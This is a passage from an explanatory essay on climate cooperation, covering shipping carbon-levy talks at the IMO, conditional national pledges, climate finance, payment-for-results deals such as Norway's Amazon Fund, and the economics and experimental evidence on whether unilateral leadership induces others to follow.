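IMO members approved the draft in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16, according to Green Award's *MEPC 83* (2025). They were due to adopt it that October, but a group led by the United States and Saudi Arabia won a vote to postpone the decision for a year. In spring 2026 the members set up a working group to settle their differences, as the IMO reported in *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026). The group finished on 27 November without an agreed text. Most of the states that spoke there still supported the original design, according to a summary by University College London in Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working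 Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026). Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports that several delegations now argued that the treaty the framework would amend does not allow mandatory contributions.

The IMO's December meeting ended on 4 December 2026 without a vote on the framework. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, argued that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make it harder to write guidelines and set up verification later. This is a practical difficulty for Weitzman's majority rule. The IMO can vote, but it relies on governments to apply the rules to ships, and a government that has lost the vote can apply them badly.

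Members instead approved the outline of a weaker package, described in Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). The package replaces the two sets of targets with a single set that would split in two at an unspecified later date, and leaves the new targets undecided. It also adds an option, based on a proposal from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq, for companies to invest in projects that reduce shipping emissions instead of paying into the fund. These investments could earn a return, which would undermine the common measure, because a company that pays $380 a tonne bears a cost its rivals can see, while one that invests the same money in a profitable project may bear none.

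Negotiators will work on a legal text based on this outline in April 2027. Under the current plan, the rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than first intended, and ships would have to comply from January 2030. In *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026), the World Resources Institute blames a handful of countries for the delay and says most countries supported the core design. Shipowners also want a global rule. Gao reports that their main association, the International Chamber of Shipping, was disappointed by the delay and wants IMO measures to replace regional carbon prices, so that nobody pays twice for the same emissions.

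### Carbon prices on land

Brazil, China and the European Union were among the founders of the Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets, which leaders launched in Belém around the UN climate conference of November 2025. In compliance markets, the law requires firms to hold permits for their emissions. The founders agreed to work on shared methods of measuring and accounting for emissions, and on ways their markets might eventually connect. They did not commit to a common carbon price. Shared methods would make such a commitment easier to check, but for now each member can let its own price fall to any level.

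In 2021, Parry and two IMF colleagues made a more direct proposal that a few large emitters, such as China, the European Union, India and the United States, agree on minimum carbon prices for 2030. Rich countries would charge at least $75 a tonne, middle-income countries $50 and poorer ones $25. Different minimums deal with unequal wealth without a large fund, but they give each country a reason to argue for a lower category. They also leave cheap emissions cuts in poorer countries undone while richer countries pay for expensive ones. The United States would have been one of the most important members, but it now opposes mandatory carbon pricing even for ships and has proposed that the IMO adopt a voluntary reward scheme instead.

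## National climate pledges with conditions attached

Countries that reject a common carbon price still set their own climate targets, and many attach conditions. Some offer to cut emissions further if other countries make similar cuts, as several rich countries did around the UN climate conference in Copenhagen in December 2009. Others, mostly developing countries, offer to cut more if others help pay. These offers now appear in nationally determined contributions (NDCs), the climate pledges that members of the Paris Agreement submit every five years.

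### Europe's offer of 30 per cent

In March 2007 the EU's leaders promised to cut emissions by 20 per cent from 1990 levels by 2020, whatever other countries did. They would raise the cut to 30 per cent if other developed countries committed themselves to "comparable emission reductions" and the more advanced developing countries contributed "adequately according to their responsibilities and respective capabilities". The EU repeated the offer in January 2010, when it registered its target under the Copenhagen Accord, a political statement rather than a treaty.

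The EU itself decided whether its condition had been met. Under a 2009 law, the European Commission would assess any suitable global agreement within three months of the EU signing it, then propose tighter limits for governments and the European Parliament to approve. The Copenhagen summit produced no such agreement, and in May 2010 the Commission concluded that other countries had not met the conditions.

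The Commission's report also gave the EU a reason to adopt the 30 per cent target even though its conditions had not been met. The recession had lowered the estimated cost in 2020 of meeting the 20 per cent target from €70 billion to €48 billion. A 30 per cent cut would now cost €81 billion, only €11 billion more than the original estimate for 20 per cent. The British, French and German environment ministers called for the higher target that summer, but Poland, which relied heavily on coal, opposed it, and the EU kept the 20 per cent target.

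The EU's emissions in 2020 were about 31 per cent below the 1990 level. The pandemic accounts for part of that fall, but emissions were already down by about a quarter in 2019. The EU had withheld the promise of deeper cuts more than the cuts themselves, which made its offer a weak inducement to anyone who foresaw this.

### Australia's three targets

Australia measured its targets for 2020 from its emissions in 2000, and spelled out its conditions in more detail.

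| Target | Condition |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| Up to 15% | A weaker global agreement, with substantial restraint by major developing economies and commitments by advanced economies comparable to Australia's |
| 25% | A global agreement capable of holding greenhouse gases at or below the equivalent of 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide |

The government added numbers to these descriptions. The 25 per cent target required advanced economies together to promise cuts of at least 25 per cent below 1990 levels, and major developing economies to aim for emissions at least 20 per cent below business as usual. The 15 per cent target required advanced economies to promise cuts of between 15 and 25 per cent.

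After Copenhagen, the developed countries' pledges added up to a cut of roughly 12 per cent if each country took its lower figure and 18 per cent if each took its higher one. That put the 25 per cent target out of reach. Whether the condition for Australia's 15 per cent target was met depended partly on the EU moving to 30 per cent, but the EU was waiting for countries such as Australia to do more. Both could stay at their lower figures without breaking their word. Nobody had the job of reading all the offers together and looking for the highest set of targets that satisfied everyone's conditions.

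Australia later had something close to an independent judge of whether its conditions had been met. In February 2014 the Climate Change Authority, a public body that advises the government, found that other countries had done enough to justify going beyond 5 per cent. It recommended 15 per cent, plus another 4 percentage points from surplus credits that Australia held under the Kyoto Protocol. A new government, in office since the previous September, kept the target at 5 per cent. The conditions were precise enough for an outsider to check, but the government, which would have had to meet a higher target, still made the decision.

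### What counts as comparable

The word "comparable" leaves open which figures to compare. At Copenhagen the United States offered a cut of 17 per cent from 2005, subject to legislation that the Senate never passed. As with their later Paris pledges, the United States and the EU used different base years:

| Target for 2020 | Measured from 1990 | Measured from 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 20% | about 14% |
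| United States | about 4% | 17% |

The EU's promised emissions cut was about five times as large as that of the United States when measured from 1990, but smaller when measured from 2005. Measuring from 1990 includes the reductions from the collapse of heavy industry in eastern Europe and Britain's switch from coal to gas. Measuring from 2005 means the United States does not have to offset the growth in its emissions during the 1990s.

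Population growth also affects how the pledges compare. Australia's population grew by about a third between 2000 and 2020, so a 5 per cent cut in total emissions meant a cut of about 30 per cent per person. The EU's population grew much less, and its 20 per cent target meant a cut of about 25 per cent per person from 1990. Australia could therefore present its lowest target as more demanding than Europe's. Comparing costs would give another ranking, because a country that already gets its electricity from dams has fewer cheap cuts left than one that burns coal.

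A government that wants to keep its lower target can nearly always find a measure on which other countries fall short. Naming the measure in advance prevents this, but the condition must also specify whether the others have to promise cuts or make them. The United States never wrote its target into law, yet its emissions in 2020 were more than 17 per cent below the 2005 level, partly because of cheap gas and the pandemic. If another country's condition had required an American law, it would never have been met, and if it had required actual cuts, that country would not have known the result until its own deadline arrived.

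### Pledges that depend on money

At Paris, conditions on other countries' cuts largely disappeared from rich countries' pledges, as Harstad notes, though some developing countries asked for transfers.

Pauw and colleagues examined all 168 first-round NDCs in a 2020 article and found that 136 were at least partly conditional on support. Countries asked for finance, technology and training. The conditions were often poorly defined, and the costs that countries did estimate totalled more than the $100 billion a year that rich countries had promised for all climate purposes. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) counts more than 120 countries with explicitly conditional commitments, including those whose condition is policy in other countries. Governments have since been replacing these pledges, and 167 parties had submitted new ones by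 18 November 2026, according to a draft conference decision, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026).

Indonesia's 2022 pledge is typical. Indonesia promised to keep its 2030 emissions about 32 per cent below business as usual with its own resources, and about 43 per cent below with international support, a difference of some 325 million tonnes a year. Pledges like this don't specify what half the support would achieve, or who decides whether enough has arrived. Kenya went further in 2020 by estimating that its plans would cost $62 billion by 2030 and asking others for 87 per cent of that. Donors then knew the price, but they still had no test for when Kenya would have to make the cuts. Both countries measured their cuts against a forecast of business as usual, which a country can exaggerate, as with the matching agreements described earlier.

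The conditional parts would make a modest difference to the climate. In its annual Emissions Gap Report, the UN Environment Programme compares countries' pledges with what the Paris goals require. UNEP (2025) projected the following warming by the end of the century:

| What countries do | Projected warming |
|---|---|
| Continue current policies | up to 2.8°C |
| Also deliver the unconditional parts of their pledges | up to 2.5°C |
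| Deliver the conditional parts too | up to 2.3°C |

According to the Mail & Guardian, the same report found that the unconditional parts of the pledges alone would leave 2030 emissions 12 billion tonnes above a path that limits warming to 2°C, and that the conditional parts would remove only about 2 billion tonnes of that excess. Much of the world's emissions come from places such as China and the EU, whose targets don't depend on foreign money.

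The 2026 edition raises projected warming to 2.6°C if countries fully implement their pledges, according to Renewable Matter's *Emissions Gap Report 2026*, which attributes the increase to the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and to revised estimates of past emissions. Even if donors met every condition and countries then fulfilled their pledges, emissions in 2035 would be 6 billion tonnes above a path that keeps warming below 2°C, according to the UN report's summary, which Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reproduces.

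### What donors have paid

At Copenhagen, developed countries also set themselves a goal of raising $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. They first reached it in 2022, with $115.9 billion, and the total rose to $132.8 billion in 2023 and $136.7 billion in 2024, according to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026). The OECD also reports that nearly two-thirds of the money went towards cutting emissions, and that $30.5 billion of the 2024 total was private investment that public money had helped attract.

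In 2024 countries agreed on a new climate finance goal of $300 billion a year by 2035, and a looser one of $1.3 trillion from all public and private sources (Thwaites, 2026, *Five Things to Watch on Climate Finance at COP31*). To reach $300 billion, finance would have to grow by about 7 per cent a year from its 2024 level, but it grew by 3 per cent in 2024. New promises of public money fell by more than 70 per cent in 2026 (Gabbatiss, 2026, *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*). This gives little reason to expect faster growth, although pledges in one year differ from payments in that year.

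These totals don't show how many conditions donors have met, because the finance goal is collective and doesn't tie payments to particular NDCs. Rich countries could reach $300 billion while most conditional pledges went unfunded. Most public climate finance comes as loans, and low-income countries received only 7 per cent of the 2024 total, according to Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024*. A country that borrows to build a solar plant has to repay the loan, so a dollar of finance covers much less than a dollar of the cost.

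### Ecuador's offer to leave its oil in the ground

In 2007 President Rafael Correa of Ecuador offered to leave about 846 million barrels of oil in the ground for good if the rest of the world paid half of what his country would lose. The oil, around a fifth of Ecuador's reserves, lay under Yasuní, a national park in the Amazon that is home to some of the richest wildlife on Earth and to Indigenous groups who avoid outside contact. Correa's government put half the loss at $3.6 billion, payable over 13 years. It estimated that the plan would prevent 407 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, so donors would pay about $9 for each tonne avoided.

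The UN Development Programme opened a trust fund for the money in 2010, and Ecuador was to spend the proceeds on renewable energy, forests and social programmes. Larger donors would receive certificates that Ecuador would have to redeem if it drilled. The government said it would abandon the plan unless it had $100 million by the end of 2011. It announced that it had met this target with $116 million, but this included debt relief from Italy and German aid that did not go through the fund.

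In August 2013 Correa cancelled the offer and said the world had failed Ecuador. The fund had received $13.3 million, less than 0.4 per cent of the target. Ecuador's legislature approved drilling that October, and production began in 2016.

Much of the failure was due to free-riding, since no donor could expect its own contribution to decide the outcome. The certificates, like refundable pledges, only reduced the risk of paying for nothing.

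Donors also doubted the promise itself. It had no end date, so it would have to bind every later government, and a refund without interest was a mild penalty for breaking it. By 2013 Correa valued the oil at more than $18 billion, so a government could have returned the full $3.6 billion, drilled, and still been far better off. Dirk Niebel, Germany's development minister, also objected that paying a country not to do something would set a precedent. Other oil producers could have asked for the same terms.

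Donors also couldn't tell whether Ecuador would drill if they refused to pay. The government kept a drilling plan ready, which made its threat believable but its commitment to the park look weaker. In August 2023, about 59 per cent of Ecuadorian voters chose to stop production in that part of Yasuní without any compensation. The government began closing wells a year later and said the work would take until 2029. The vote shows how hard it is for a payer to know what a country would do without the money, though it came after years of drilling and campaigning and so doesn't prove that Ecuador would have left the oil in the ground without payment in 2007.

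### Paying for results

Norway avoided some of these problems by paying Brazil for forest protection it had already achieved. In 2008 Norway promised up to $1 billion for the Amazon Fund, which a Brazilian state bank manages. Brazil's space agency uses satellite images to measure how much forest is cleared each year. The fund's formula subtracted that area from a past average, initially 19,500 square kilometres a year. Each square kilometre below the average counted as about 36,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide and, at $5 a tonne, allowed the fund to accept about $183,000 in donations. In 2010, when about 7,000 square kilometres were cleared, the formula would have allowed some $2.3 billion, far more than donors gave.

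The test needed no judgement about whether an effort was "comparable" or support was "adequate". Norway could also stop paying if clearing rose, so it didn't have to wait for other donors or trust a promise about the distant future. This is Schelling's method of dividing a large promise into small instalments.

Norway stopped paying into Brazil's Amazon Fund in 2019, after President Jair Bolsonaro's government dissolved the committees that oversaw it. Annual forest clearing in the Amazon rose to about 13,000 square kilometres by 2021. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva revived the fund when he took office in 2023, donors returned, and clearing fell to about 6,300 square kilometres in 2024. The conditions protected Norway from paying for failure, but they could not make the money attractive to a government with other priorities.

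The amount of forest the payments saved is also uncertain. Annual clearing had already fallen from about 27,800 square kilometres in 2004 to 12,900 in 2008, before Norway paid anything, mainly because Brazil enforced its laws better and soy traders stopped buying from newly cleared land. The evidence is better for Guyana, which Norway promised up to $250 million in 2009. Roopsind, Sohngen and Brandt (2019) compared Guyana with a weighted combination of similar countries and estimated that the programme reduced tree loss by 35 per cent while it ran. Tree loss rose again after the payments ended.

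Disputes can arise even when a condition is measurable, so a conditional promise of money needs someone to judge the payer's conduct as well as the recipient's. In 2010, Norway made a similar offer of up to $1 billion to Indonesia. Indonesia ended the agreement in 2021, complaining that Norway had not paid the first $56 million for emissions Indonesia had already avoided. The two countries reached a new agreement the next year, and Norway then paid.

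### Fairness or avoidance

Supporters of conditional NDCs see them as a fair division of costs. Under the 1992 UN climate convention, what developing countries do depends on whether developed countries provide the finance and technology they promised. Pauw and colleagues found that the least developed countries and small island states, which have contributed least to climate change, were more likely than others to attach conditions, as one would expect if poverty were the reason. How donors spend their money also supports the case for conditions. The campaign group 350.org, in *New OECD figures show climate finance reaching $136.7bn in 2024* (2026), calls the reported progress overstated, too slow and "increasingly unjust".

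The less charitable interpretation is that a condition lets a government announce a large pledge that it never expects to have to fulfill. Many conditions are vague, which fits this interpretation, since a country that wanted the money would have reason to specify what it would deliver in return. Aid can give recipients an incentive not to act effectively because, as Aklin and colleagues point out, a recipient that solves its problem may lose its claim to future transfers. Vague conditions may also discourage aid, because foreign publics are less willing to fund countries that promise little unconditionally.

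Countries may write vague conditions in good faith, however. Estimating the cost of rebuilding an energy system takes expertise that many poor countries lack, which is why they ask for training as well as money. Rich countries have also given them little reason to make these estimates, since no donor is obliged to respond to even the most precise request.

Voters' preferences give some support to the fairness interpretation, but only for certain kinds of conditional pledge. Aklin and colleagues surveyed more than 10,000 people in large emitting countries, asking them to choose between pledges their own country could make. Respondents generally preferred unconditional cuts up to the level described as necessary to prevent damaging climate change, and favoured conditions only on cuts beyond it. Even in middle-income countries that receive large transfers, respondents did not prefer a small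 unconditional cut combined with a larger conditional one, the kind of pledge their governments often make.

Donors can also fail to keep their commitments. In 2021 and 2022, groups of rich countries promised South Africa, Indonesia and Vietnam a total of about $44 billion, mostly in loans and private investment, to help them move away from coal. These partnerships came closer than most climate finance to meeting the conditions in particular countries' pledges. In March 2025 the United States withdrew from all three.

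## Whether going first leads others to follow

A country can also cut its emissions unconditionally and hope that others follow. Sturm and Weimann (2004), in *Unilateral Emissions Abatement*, quote a German environment minister who said in 2002 that Germany "remains the leader in international climate protection" and had to keep that position. Going first leaves a country with less to offer conditionally, because it can't offer a tonne it has already cut in exchange for another country's cut.

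### Why others may do less

The best-known argument against leading comes from Hoel's *Global environmental problems* (1991). Hoel considered what happens if one country cuts emissions more than its own interest requires while all the others remain selfish.

In the earlier example of a common carbon price, every unit of emissions cut brought the same benefit, so no country had a reason to react to what the others did. Hoel assumes that each further unit is worth less than the last. Suppose countries A and B have together cut *Q* units. The next unit is worth 12 − *Q* to each country and costs 2*q* for a country that has already cut *q* units. If both follow their own interest, each cuts 3 units, because the next unit is then worth 6 and costs 6.

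Now A decides to cut 4.5 units. If B still cut 3, its last unit would cost 6 but be worth only 4.5. B therefore reduces its cut to 2.5, where the last unit's cost and benefit are both 5.

| | A's cut | B's cut | Total cut | A's net gain | B's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both follow their own interest | 3 | 3 | 6 | 45 | 45 |
| A goes further | 4.5 | 2.5 | 7 | 39.25 | 53.25 |

B cancels a third of A's extra effort. In *Leadership in Climate Change Mitigation*, Schwerhoff, Kornek and colleagues give a general formula for the share the follower cancels, *b*/(*b* + *c*), where *b* is how fast the benefit of a further unit falls and *c* is how fast its cost rises (1 and 2 in the example). The share is always less than one, so the total still rises. But A bears the whole cost of the improvement, and B gains more than A loses.

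The damage can be worse if the two countries negotiate afterwards. Because A has gone first, it would get 39.25 instead of 45 if talks failed, while B would get 53.25. B therefore has less to fear from failure and can demand easier terms. In Hoel's model, the countries may then agree on a smaller total cut than if A had waited. But under a common bargaining rule, which maximises the product of their gains from agreeing, the total hardly changes and A makes much more of the cut. Each country cuts 4 units if A has not gone first, whereas A cuts about 4.9 and B about 3.2 if it has. Hoel concluded that it "might not be particularly sensible" for environmental groups to press their government to cut alone (quoted in Brandt 2003, *Unilateral actions*).

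Markets can also undo part of a leader's cut without any government deciding to free-ride. When one country burns less oil, the world price falls and others burn more. If the country charges its factories for their emissions, some production moves abroad.

However, Hoel said explicitly that he was not asking whether one country's action might lead others to act similarly, which is what advocates of leadership hope for.

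### How an example could spread

Schwerhoff and colleagues list six ways in which a leader's cuts could lead others to cut more. Two depend on attitudes, since other governments may want to return a favour or come to see cutting emissions as what a respectable country does. The rest depend on knowledge. A leader can develop cheaper technology, show which policies work, and reveal what cutting emissions costs.

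Even if everybody is selfish, going first can lead others to follow by revealing information about costs. Suppose a cut by either of two countries brings each of them 3, and only the leader knows whether a cut costs 2 or 7. A follower that thinks both equally likely does nothing, because it expects to pay 4.5 and gain only 3. It has no reason to believe the leader's claim that the cost is 2, since the leader would benefit from the follower's cut at either cost. But if the leader cuts, the follower can infer that the cost is 2, because at a cost of 7 the leader would lose even if both countries cut, receiving 6 and paying 7. The follower then cuts too, because it gains 3 and pays 2.

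The signal fails if the high cost is 5 instead of 7. A leader with high costs could then cut, persuade the follower to join, and end up 1 better off, so the follower has reason to suspect a bluff. The two countries' costs must also be similar, or the follower learns little from the leader's experience. Brandt adds that the country most likely to go first is the one that expects the strongest response from others, and it will often have overestimated that response. He compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the prize's value.

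A leader can also influence others through trade by charging for the emissions embodied in its imports. This removes some of the advantage of producing in a country without a carbon price. The charge is conditional, because exporters can avoid it if their own country sets a similar price.

Cheaper technology, better information and trade pressure change what is in a follower's own interest, so only the channels that work through attitudes require followers to give something up for the common good. Schwerhoff and colleagues conclude that the positive reactions may well outweigh the negative ones, but they show this only in simple theoretical models and concede that most of the effects are hard to quantify. They expect a leader to have most influence if it is good at developing technology and policy, other countries trust it, and its economy resembles those of the largest emitters. A small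 country can also have influence by showing what a strict policy costs.

### Leaders in the laboratory

Many people return favours, which economists call conditional cooperation. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, measured how common it is among 44 students in Zurich. The students played a game once, in groups of four, with 20 tokens each. Every token a student contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each member of the group. Each student filled in a table stating how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three. In each group, one randomly chosen student's table determined that student's actual contribution.

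| What students did as the others gave more | Number of students |
|---|---|
| Gave more | 22 |
| Gave nothing throughout | 13 |
| Gave more up to about half the tokens, then less | 6 |
| Other patterns | 3 |

Fewer than a third of the students entered zero everywhere, as a selfish student would have. But only four of the 22 conditional cooperators exactly matched what the others gave, and most of the rest gave somewhat less. Fischbacher and colleagues think this explains why contributions usually decline when a group plays repeatedly. Even one free rider can make contributions decline. Suppose three members of a group start by giving 20 tokens each and the fourth always gives nothing. If the three then match the average of what the other members gave in the previous round, each of them gives 13.3 tokens in the second round, 8.9 in the third and 5.9 in the fourth.

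A leader might stop the decline by giving the others a reason to start high. In Moxnes and van der Heijden's *The Effect of Leadership in a Public Bad Experiment*, people could make investments that harmed the group, much as emissions do. Twelve groups of five played ten rounds with a leader, who decided first and in public, and ten without one. Followers invested 15 per cent less in the harmful option when a leader set a good example. Sturm and Weimann note that this response was too weak to make leading profitable for the leader.

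In *Leading-by-example*, Eisenkopf and Kölpin (2023) pooled data from 14 studies in which 369 groups played similar public goods games, based on a design by Güth and colleagues (2007). Groups with a leader contributed more than groups without one, and the difference lasted. But followers contributed less than their leaders, so leaders earned less than followers. Güth and colleagues also let some groups decide whether to have a leader. Only a minority managed to appoint one, although groups with leaders did much better.

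Sturm and Weimann tested Hoel's model directly. They taught 120 economics students how the game worked, including what selfish players would do, and described it as a conference on cutting emissions. In half the groups of five, all players chose their cuts at the same time, while in the other half one player chose first. The table covers the 12 groups in which the leader received no additional benefit from cuts.

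| | Leader's cut | Each follower's cut | Total cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| All choose at once: selfish prediction | 30 | 47 | 218 |
| All choose at once: actual average | 40 | 52 | 247 |
| Leader goes first: selfish prediction | 18 | 48 | 211 |
| Leader goes first: actual average | 53 | 61 | 297 |
| Best for the group | 79 | 79 | 397 |

A selfish country that goes first should cut less than it otherwise would, because it knows the others will partly make up the difference. Most leaders in the experiment cut more instead. Across its two versions, one of which gave leaders an additional benefit, ten of the 12 leaders started close to the level that was best for the group. In three of the 12 groups, nearly everyone followed until the end. In seven, most followers exploited the leader and the few others who cooperated. The average total was higher with a leader in both versions, but with only six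 groups in each condition, chance could explain the difference. Leaders earned no more than players in the same role who chose at the same time as everyone else.

Cettolin and Riedl (2011), in *Partial Coercion, Conditional Cooperation, and Self-Commitment in Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods*, put people in groups of three with 50 tokens each and forced one randomly chosen member to contribute at least 13 or at least 38. The other two expected more from that member but gave no more. The results were much the same when players could volunteer to be bound by these minimums, so the reason is probably not only that people feel they owe nothing to someone who had no choice.

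These experiments suggest that a good example raises contributions somewhat, at the leader's expense, and that the result depends heavily on who the followers are. Governments may not respond as students do. *Cooperation in the climate commons* (Carattini, Levin and Tavoni, 2017) follows the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who argued that people may cooperate even on a global problem if they trust others to do the same and can see that they do. She pointed to the many cities, regions and companies that had cut emissions without a treaty. In 2015 the UN estimated that about 200 such initiatives might cut emissions by between 2.5 and 3.3 billion tonnes a year, about a twentieth of the world total.

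### What voters want

Governments need voters' support for expensive policies, so it matters whether voters want their country to act only if others do. Tingley and Tomz (2014) surveyed people in 26 countries and found little support for strict reciprocity. According to Aklin and colleagues, respondents wanted their country to do more when others did more, but did not want it to do less when others did too little. Tingley and Tomz found much more support for pressuring polluters by other means, such as economic sanctions.

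Later surveys differ on how much voters care about reciprocity. In one that Aklin and colleagues describe, it mattered to Norwegians and Swedes, but Americans and Canadians showed little interest in it. Another found that people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States wanted other countries to reciprocate, mainly for reasons of fairness.

Aklin and colleagues tested conditional pledges directly, in three experiments in ten countries just before the UN climate conference of 2021. In one, they told respondents that countries would need to cut emissions by 30 per cent on average by 2030, and asked how much their own country should promise. Later in the survey, respondents read about a hypothetical pledge by a foreign country and answered again. The survey set this pledge relative to each person's first answer. Someone who had said 40 per cent might read that China would cut 30, 40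 or 50 per cent whatever others did, or that it would cut 40 per cent and another 10 percentage points if other countries agreed to the same.

Only the unconditional pledge of 50 per cent made such a person want slightly more from their own country. The pledge of 40 per cent plus a conditional 10 did not. A pledge of 30 per cent plus a conditional 10 made people want less than an unconditional 40 did, although both could lead to the same cut. Whether respondents thought the foreign country was similar to their own made no consistent difference.

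In a second experiment, respondents chose which of two hypothetical developing countries should have priority for climate aid. They were less willing to help a country that made the last 10 percentage points of its pledged cuts conditional on aid, unless it also promised large unconditional cuts, which few developing countries do. In the third experiment, described earlier, placing conditions on the largest cuts pledged by respondents' own country raised support by about 5 percentage points. Aklin and colleagues conclude that conditional pledges appeal mainly to voters at home.

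This is the most direct evidence that going first persuades people better than offering to go together, but the test was narrow. Respondents read about a single foreign country and had no reason to think that their own country's choice would decide whether the other 10 per cent happened. A conditional offer is supposed to work by making others pivotal, and the experiment left that out. Respondents also wanted smaller cuts after reading about a foreign pledge below their own preferred level than after reading about one that matched it. This fits poorly with the view that people decide what their country should do without much regard for what others do.

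### Conflict at home

Aklin and Mildenberger, who also worked on this survey, had argued in 2020 that free-riding is the wrong explanation for weak climate policy. They think the main conflict is within each country, between those who would gain from climate policy and those who would lose, such as coal companies and their workers, and that a country acts when the potential winners are in power. If they are right, neither a good example nor a conditional offer from abroad will make much difference.

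They point out that governments have adopted climate policies whatever other countries did, with or without a treaty to limit free-riding. They also argue that inaction, the usual evidence for free-riding, fits their own explanation just as well. In 1997, for example, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that set no limits for developing countries. The senators may have feared that China would free-ride, or they may have wanted a respectable reason to protect American coal and oil.

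Australia is a good example of Aklin and Mildenberger's argument, because a change of government affected its climate policy more than anything that happened abroad. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and abolished it in 2014, after an election brought the policy's opponents to power. The new government also rejected advice that other countries' efforts justified a higher emissions target.

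Their critics answer that countries can free-ride without watching each other. In the earlier ten-country example, a selfish country cuts 1 unit whatever the others do, although all would be better off if each cut 10 units. Kennard and Schnakenberg made this point formally in a 2023 reply. Evidence that governments act without waiting for others therefore doesn't rule out free-riding, because free-riding would affect how much they do.

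Domestic conflict over climate policy also depends partly on what happens abroad. A steelmaker that would fight a carbon price if it alone had to pay may accept one that its foreign rivals also pay. Aklin and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rowan, which found that countries make more ambitious pledges after their trading partners adopt climate policies, but not after their partners announce more ambitious pledges. This finding is more encouraging for countries that act first than for those that offer to act if others do.

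Both explanations can be true of the same country. A conditional offer can fail, however good its terms, because the government receiving it lacks a majority to accept it. Even if every country elected a government that wanted climate policy, each would still be tempted to do only as much as benefited itself.

### German solar panels

Germany's solar subsidies are probably the best case for going first. A law passed in 2000 guaranteed anyone who installed solar panels a fixed price for their electricity for 20 years, at about 50 cents per kilowatt-hour. This was more than three times what households then paid for power. In 2010 Germany installed over 40 per cent of the world's new panels, although it is not a sunny country. German consumers paid for this and other renewable power through a surcharge on their bills, which peaked at nearly 7 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2017.

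German demand for solar panels gave manufacturers, increasingly Chinese ones, a reason to build large factories and improve their methods. The price of panels fell by about 90 per cent during the 2010s. In 2024 China installed about 277 gigawatts of solar power, more than 15 times as much as Germany. By then solar was often the cheapest way to generate electricity, so China had a reason to install it even without wanting to reciprocate.

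Germany shares the credit for cheaper solar panels with other governments. Japan, Spain, Italy and California also paid for panels when they were expensive, the United States had funded much of the early research, and Chinese governments helped their manufacturers with land and cheap loans. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) attributed about 60 per cent of the fall in panel costs between 1980 and 2012 to government policies that enlarged the market. Many countries adopted such policies, each without waiting for the rest. If Germany had made its solar subsidies conditional on others doing the same, prices might have fallen later.

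The example applies best to things that become cheaper as people make more of them. Leaving oil in the ground or closing a factory does not create a cheaper product for others to buy, so a leader that does either must rely more on goodwill or pressure to get others to follow.

### A carbon charge at the border

The European Union has applied that kind of pressure since January 2026, when it began charging for the emissions from producing certain imports, including steel, aluminium, cement and fertiliser. Importers must buy certificates at a price tied to the price of permits in the EU's carbon market. They can deduct any carbon price the producer has already paid at home.

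Suppose that making a tonne of steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide and that a permit costs €80, so the full charge is €160. If the exporting country introduces a carbon price of €30, the importer pays the EU only €100, and the exporter's government collects the other €60. The country can therefore collect money that would otherwise go to the EU, without adding to the total cost of the steel it sells to Europe. Importers pay only part of the full charge at first, because the EU is phasing it in until 2034 as it withdraws free permits from its own producers.

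Several countries passed carbon-pricing laws or widened existing schemes after the EU proposed its carbon border charge in 2021. India adopted rules for a carbon market in 2023, Brazil passed a law to create one in December 2024, and China extended its own market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025. Turkey, which sells around 40 per cent of its exports to the EU, passed a climate law in July 2025 that provides for emissions trading. Britain plans its own border charge from 2027.

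The timing suggests that the charge had some influence, and in Turkey, where exporters had the most to lose, officials publicly gave it as a reason. The EU's influence is less clear elsewhere, because China had been testing regional carbon markets since 2013 and Brazil had debated a national one for years. Carbon prices outside Europe are also mostly far below the EU's, so exporters from a country with a carbon market can still owe most of the charge at the border.

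Exporters can also reduce the charge without cutting emissions. A company with one clean steel plant and one dirty one can send the clean steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. Some governments resent the pressure. India has called the charge unfair, and Russia began a dispute over it at the World Trade Organization in 2025.

The charge nevertheless gives others a stronger reason to follow than the EU's vague offer of a 30 per cent cut did. An exporting country can calculate what it would save with a carbon price of its own, and it does not have to wait for anyone else. The EU could impose such a charge only because it had gone first and made its own producers pay for their emissions.

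### After the United States left Paris

If leaders attract followers, a large country that abandons an agreement might lead others to leave too. Hoel's model predicts instead that the others would do slightly more to make up for the loss. The United States has twice abandoned an agreement, which provides two tests of these predictions.

President Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, and it was formally outside from November 2020 to February 2021. No other country left, and Nicaragua and Syria, the last two to stay out, joined within months of the announcement. In September 2020 China promised to become carbon neutral before 2060. That December the EU raised its 2030 target from a 40 per cent cut in emissions to at least 55 per cent. Neither followed the American example, but they were not necessarily making up for it, because both had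 their own reasons and by December Joe Biden had won the presidency and promised to rejoin.

The second departure, in January 2026, came at a worse time for climate policy. Most governments still filed new pledges under the agreement, but the largest emitters were cautious. China had promised in 2025 to cut its emissions by 7 to 10 per cent from their peak by 2035. The EU had settled on a 90 per cent cut by 2040, of which up to 5 percentage points could come from credits bought abroad.

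With aid, other governments seem more likely to have followed the United States in cutting back, since new promises of climate finance fell steeply in 2026. But several European governments were cutting foreign aid to pay for defence, so the American example may not have been the main cause.

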